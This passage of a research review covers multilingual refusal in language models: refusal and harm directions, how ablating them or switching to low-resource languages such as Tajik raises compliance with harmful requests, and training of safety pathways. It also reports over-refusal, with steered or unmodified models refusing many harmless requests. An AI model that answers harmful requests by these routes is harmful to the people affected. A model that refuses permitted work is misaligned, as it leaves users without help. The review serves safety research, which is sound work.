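Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*). The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with, before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction, and how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests.

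| | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, unmodified model | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Complied, English direction added | not reported | about 1% | about 41% | about 43% |
| Separation score | 0.356 | 0.169 | 0.046 | 0.065 |

The separation score is a silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be the average distance from its activation to the others in its own group (harmful or harmless) and $b$ the average distance to the other group. The score is the average of

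$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that overlap.

Without intervention, the model almost never refused harmful requests in Tajik, but adding a direction computed from English made it refuse more than half of them. This shows that the model can refuse in Tajik. It doesn't show that the model can tell when to refuse, because the researcher added the direction to every request. Adding it to harmless requests would probably have produced refusals too.

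#### When compliance is already high

Ivanova also ran the reverse test, removing each language's direction to see whether compliance rose. If the model already complied with most requests, a high rate after removal can make a direction seem to work when it does nothing. The model complied with 92 per cent of the harmful Tajik requests both before and after Ivanova removed the Tajik direction.

Ivanova corrects for this by asking how much of the possible rise took place. If $c_0$ is compliance before the change and $c_1$ is compliance after it, the score is

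$$\Delta=\frac{c_1-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

For the Tajik direction on Tajik requests, $\Delta$ is 0. For the Bashkir direction on Tajik requests, compliance was again high, at 84.6 per cent, but this was below the starting figure, so $\Delta$ is about −0.9. The raw figures also understate the effect of removing the English direction. Compliance in Tajik rose by only 7 percentage points, to 99.1 per cent, but that was nearly nine-tenths of the possible rise.

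Dividing by a small number magnifies noise, so scores for Bashkir and Tajik are less certain than those for English. For example, the Belarusian direction scored 0.13 on Bashkir, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for compliance after its removal is 86.9 to 92.1 per cent. This includes the starting rate of 87.9 per cent, so removing the direction may have had no effect.

With this correction, the English and Belarusian directions worked on nearly every language in the test, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work reliably on any, including their own. Ivanova concludes that refusal directions vary in how universal they are. If the model's activations hardly distinguish harmful Bashkir requests from harmless ones, the difference between the two averages will be mostly noise, so the Bashkir direction's failure does not show that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for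 Bashkir. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer Ivanova used but more similar to it in later layers, so the choice of layer may hide some of the agreement, as it can with truth probes.

All this evidence comes from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps more with Belarusian and Tajik than with Bashkir.

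### Recognition and response

Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven behaviour to the model's often failing, outside English, to separate harmful requests clearly from harmless ones. The refusal direction itself is much the same in every language. On this view, a model can share its way of refusing across languages without sharing the recognition of harm that should trigger it. Ivanova's separation scores fit this explanation well, since they are lowest in the two languages where the model refused least.

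In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, however, poor separation between harmful and harmless requests can't fully explain why the models comply with more harmful requests in some languages than in others. Llama separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba (0.317) than in German (0.218), but it complied with 83 per cent of the harmful Yoruba requests and only 3.5 per cent of the harmful German ones. Qwen shows the same pattern.

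Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that the models usually do represent the harm. They tested the same three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9 per cent in six low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues scored each request by how far its activation lay along a direction computed from the high-resource languages. The score ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUC of more than 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

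However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, and that can be enough to prevent a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 6, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The averages in this table are invented.

| | Average, harmful | Average, harmless | AUC | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
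| Low-resource language | 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 31% | 1% |
| Low-resource language, threshold lowered to 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |

AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays high when all the harmful scores fall but still mostly exceed the harmless ones. The model still has information about harm in the low-resource language, but the scores are too low to cross a threshold that suits English. Lowering the threshold recovers most of the refusals but also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, because harmful and harmless scores are closer together than in English.

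This explains much of the apparent disagreement. A silhouette score measures distance in every direction, so variation unrelated to harm can lower it even when one direction still ranks the requests well. A faint signal is enough to count as recognition for a researcher with a probe, but it doesn't help a user whose model doesn't act on it. Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions as their harmless requests, so a high AUC could partly reflect differences in topic.

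They tested their explanation by recalibrating the models. A simple classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, judged whether each request was harmful. The method added the direction for requests judged harmful and removed it for the rest. Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.8 to 12.7 per cent.

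Gemma and Qwen still answered some harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had judged 94 per cent of these requests harmless, so the weak point was recognition. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68 per cent of them and the method had added the direction, but the model answered anyway, so those failures were in the response. The title's claim that these are not representation failures is therefore too strong for Gemma.

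#### Measuring the two separately

Wang and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" and Aziz and colleagues a "harmfulness direction" in the same way, by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. A direction computed this way can mix the model's recognition of harm with its refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) computed two separate directions, one by comparing harmful with harmless requests and the other by comparing cases where the model refused with cases where it complied.

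A study of Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages, used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The twins test whether the model can distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than unrelated everyday instructions would. In the middle of the network, the harm direction was nearly the same in every language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the change in activations when the model refused was almost perpendicular to the harm direction and was largest in the last layers.

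Those last layers also had less in common across languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely associated with harm. The lists for English and the Indian languages had a Jaccard overlap of 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 at the end, about the level expected by chance.

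In this model, the recognition of harm is shared but the mechanism that produces the refusal is not, which is the reverse of the pattern that Wang and colleagues describe. The harm direction still influences refusals. When Kompella and Mahajan added it throughout the model's response, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13 per cent of the harmful requests.

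Recognition was stronger in English, though. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was at least one and a half times as large as in any of the Indian languages, which fits the faint signal Aziz and colleagues found. The model also wrote 90 to 95 per cent of its reasoning for Indian-language requests in English letters, so some of the sharing may come from the model working through English.

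The evidence for distinguishing recognition from response is stronger than the evidence for any general rule about which one fails. For Qwen2.5-14B in Bashkir and Tajik, weak recognition is the most likely explanation, because the separation scores are so low and adding the English direction restored so many refusals. Sarvam-30B's failures seem to occur more between recognizing the harm and refusing. A tester who sees only that a model answered a harmful request can't tell which step failed, and the two failures need different remedies.

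### Requests the model does not understand

Some apparent failures to refuse may be failures to understand the request. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it is confused or useless. In Belarusian, 24.7 per cent of the replies counted as compliance but only about 16 per cent as successful attacks. Misunderstandings are probably more common in Bashkir and Tajik, so the compliance rates there may overstate the danger considerably.

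The choice of judge matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues translated replies into English before classifying them, and found that Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 74 per cent of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify the replies and found that the same model refused 43.5 per cent, meaning it failed to refuse 56.5 per cent. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judgements 92.5 per cent of the time, and was more likely to label a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse.

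A model can also look safe because it fails to understand a request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten tool-using models in seven languages. When the models replied to harmful requests without calling a tool, 2.0 per cent of the replies were harmful. But among models with 3 to 14 billion weights, only 65.5 per cent of these replies in Lao and 54.1 per cent in Haitian Creole were refusals. Many of the others were harmless because the model couldn't understand the request or answer in that language. If such a model got better at Lao, it could become more dangerous in that language even if its safety training stayed the same.

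The four commercial models in the study refused in all 426 replies, across both languages. This differs greatly from Qwen2.5-14B's results in Tajik, which matters because the internal experiments used small or older open models. The 426 replies include only those without a tool call, though. Qwen-3.5-27B, an open model, gave no harmful replies without a tool call in any of the seven languages, but did give harmful ones after using a tool.

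### Refusing requests that only look harmful

The opposite error is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If a model refuses in English, Finnish and Swahili to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, it passes the translation test without representing what makes a request harmful. A safety test made up only of harmful requests would reward consistent refusal without measuring whether the model answers harmless requests.

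Aziz and colleagues compared their recalibration method with AdaSteer, an existing method for steering refusals, which they adapted to the same training examples. These are the average refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B in the six low-resource languages.

| Version of the model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5% | 5.9% | 26.6 |
| With recalibration | 48.0% | 6.5% | 41.5 |
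| With adapted AdaSteer | 88.8% | 87.5% | 1.3 |

With AdaSteer, the model refuses nearly every request in every language, whether harmful or harmless. Its refusals are therefore the most consistent across languages, and AdaSteer is easily the best method if only harmful requests are counted. In Burmese, the model refused 92.2 per cent of harmless requests and 91.3 per cent of harmful ones.

Unmodified models can behave this way too. Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8 per cent of harmless ones. It distinguished harmful from harmless requests better in Swahili, where it refused 22.9 per cent of the harmful ones and 9.0 per cent of the harmless ones. A tester who looked only at harmful requests might conclude that Yoruba was the model's safest low-resource language.

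The harmless requests in that study were everyday instructions, so refusing them was a crude mistake. Near-miss controls, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, would be a harder test. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, uses such controls to measure needless refusals in each language separately, including 16 left out of the training.

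### Training that carries over better

If a model uses part of the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, training that part should improve refusals in all of them. Miao, Qiu and colleagues tested this idea in *Who Bridges Safety?* (August 2026). They looked for neurons that contribute more when a model refuses harmful requests than when it handles ordinary ones. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they were often active together on harmful requests, or if changing one altered the other. They call the resulting chains safety pathways, and found that each of nine other languages shared some of its pathways with English.

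When Miao and colleagues set the shared pathways to their usual activity on ordinary requests, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered in the other languages rose from 33 to 92 per cent on one benchmark, and the share for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31 to 53 per cent. Disrupting a random set of pathways of the same size changed each figure by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the shared pathways contribute to refusals, but it doesn't show whether they help the model recognise harm or only help it produce a refusal, because the researchers chose the neurons for their contribution to refusals.

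Miao and colleagues then trained only the English safety pathways, less than 1 per cent of each model's weights, on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. On the same benchmark, the average share of harmful requests that Llama answered across five languages fell from 24.4 to 1.0 per cent, and the share in Swahili fell from 48.6 to 1.4 per cent.

They also compared this with training on the English examples alone, which directly tests transfer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered on two benchmarks.

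| | Before training | English examples only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Training on English examples alone gave Gemma most of the benefit. It seems to have made Qwen3's MultiJail result worse, but that model's two starting figures may be swapped. In another comparison in the paper, which uses a slightly different set of languages, Qwen3 starts at 14.4 on AdvBench-x and 28.1 on MultiJail. If the figures are swapped, English training still helped on AdvBench-x and made almost no difference on MultiJail. Either way, transfer from English alone is unreliable, and adding translated examples improves it.

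Translated training examples can improve refusals even in languages they don't cover. Miao and colleagues left out one language at a time, trained Gemma on the rest, and tested it on the missing one. The share of harmful MultiJail requests it answered fell from 10.1 to 3.9 per cent, averaged over Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali. A model that had only memorised refusals language by language would not have improved. But Gemma refused about 90 per cent of these requests before the training, so the result may not extend to a language like Tajik, where Qwen2.5-14B refused 8 per cent.

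Training of this kind could also work by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Miao and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, a set of English questions that includes harmless ones with alarming wording. Needless refusals fell from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent in Gemma and from 6.4 to 4.0 per cent in Llama, but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent in Qwen3. They regard these rates as comparable to the original models', which understates the rise in Qwen3. In other languages they measured refusals only on exam questions, where the rate stayed below 1 per cent. Few exam questions look harmful, so this doesn't show whether the trained models refuse harmless but alarming questions in languages such as Swahili.

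Developers of the newest commercial models report progress on both kinds of error. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model, while still responding harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate. Overall results like these can hide a serious failure in one language. If one in 200 harmful test requests were in Tajik, answering all the Tajik requests would raise a model's overall failure rate by only half a percentage point.
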